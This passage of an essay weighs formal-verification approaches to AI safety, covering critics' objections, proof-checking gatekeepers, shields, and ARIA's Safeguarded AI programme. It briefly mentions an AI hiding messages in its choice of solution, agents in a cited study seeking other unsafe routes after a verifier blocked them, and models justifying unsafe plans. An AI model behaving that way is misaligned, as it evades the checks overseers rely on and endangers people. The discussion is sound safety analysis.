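Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, replied in a comment on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that such sound approximations are both feasible and informative. For example, a model in which anything can happen is sound but uninformative, because every action is unsafe under it. He would like to see a demonstration project.

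He also thinks that run-time monitoring, which the proposal includes, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can test that, as ModelPlex does for a car. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for the remaining risk. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But the proof doesn't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from experience.

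The safety specification poses a different problem. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program whose ordinary-looking requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To prove that the program never does this, its designers would need a description of every system it might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

Omohundro, another co-author, would instead verify the systems that an AI might attack. If engineers prove that a database server withstands every possible request, they don't have to predict what an AI will send. Similarly, for machines that make DNA, he would have a biosafety board approve a list of harmless sequences and engineers prove that the machine makes nothing else. The proof then contains no definition of harm, because the board has already judged which sequences are harmless.

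Ammann also accepts limits, and considers the approach suitable for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss such closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents the approach as a general solution. A proof about a power grid doesn't constrain an AI that writes persuasive messages, although it can make the grid harder to attack.

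The replies are strongest on the verifier. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify formally. Ammann largely agrees, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to verify the model's parameters. Omohundro describes a gatekeeper that requires a proof with every solution. The AI can find both by any method, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution takes effect. As with a shield, the guarantee doesn't depend on what happens inside the learned component.

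An AI could still hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few everyday tasks have only one correct solution; a warehouse, for example, usually has many safe routes to the loading dock.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can tell that a machine is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a back door, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates that tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that the hardware must then be protected against tampering. Somebody therefore has to inspect or trust the hardware, much as somebody has to trust the link between a database field and a customer.

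Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until AI was already too dangerous for that help to matter. The first prediction was right, since proofs about ordinary code have become easier to produce. The second remains uncertain. The 123 libraries that Claude verified are only weak evidence against it, because "the program never crashes" is an unusually easy specification to write.

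### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Dalrymple led it at first. One part, Technical Area 2, was to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the approach needs. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed. In November 2025 it explained that the programme's leaders thought they would probably choose no team, because they now expected frontier models to acquire many of these capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025).

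Instead, the programme expanded Technical Area 1, which includes a language for writing world models and specifications. Ammann, now the programme's director, set out its new direction in an updated thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. According to ARIA, the programme is turning its tools into open infrastructure and moving towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

The critics' objections are weakest in these fields, because engineers there design the objects they want to prove things about. Hatfield-Dodds himself broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, though he denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. Success with computer chips would show that the tools are useful, but it would be little evidence that anyone can model a hospital or a city street.

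### Cases that nobody foresaw

Suppose a damaged shelf is leaning over an aisle in the warehouse. The shield's model contains only vehicles, people and walls, so the shield lets the vehicle drive past. An agent that can reason about what its camera shows might realise that the vibration could bring the shelf down. The best argument for reasoning inside the agent is that the agent is there when something happens that the designer left out of the earlier analysis.

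A checker outside the agent can also notice some of these cases. The mine's checker doesn't reason about mines in general, yet it detects that high water and methane have occurred together, because the specification includes both. It misses the carbon monoxide, but so would a BDI agent whose programmer had provided no belief about carbon monoxide, since stored formulas are limited to the vocabulary that somebody gave them. The argument therefore supports including a learned component with broad knowledge, which is different from storing formal logic in the agent. That component doesn't have to choose the actions, since a separate network could watch the same aisle.

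Noticing the shelf also only helps if it changes what the vehicle does. In a BDI agent, a written plan can connect the belief "the shelf is leaning" to the action "stop", and a model checker can verify the connection. When a language model writes "the shelf may fall", that text may or may not affect its next action. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when asked to criticise it. They add that agents in the *Verifier Tax* study looked for other unsafe ways to proceed after a verifier blocked the first one.

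However, language models can be good at noticing problems. In one of the surveyed studies, they found up to 90 per cent of the errors in plans for physical tasks, though Dantas and colleagues rate that study as having a high risk of bias. Even an accurate figure would cover only the errors that someone thought to include in the test.

Designers can make the agent's warnings binding by connecting them to a mechanism outside the agent. Any hazard report could force the warehouse vehicle to stop, but none could lift a restriction that the shield imposes. Since stopping is always safe for this vehicle, the shield's proof remains valid whatever the learned component reports. A false alarm delays the vehicle, and a missed hazard leaves it no less safe than with the shield alone. But nobody can prove that the learned component will notice the leaning shelf.
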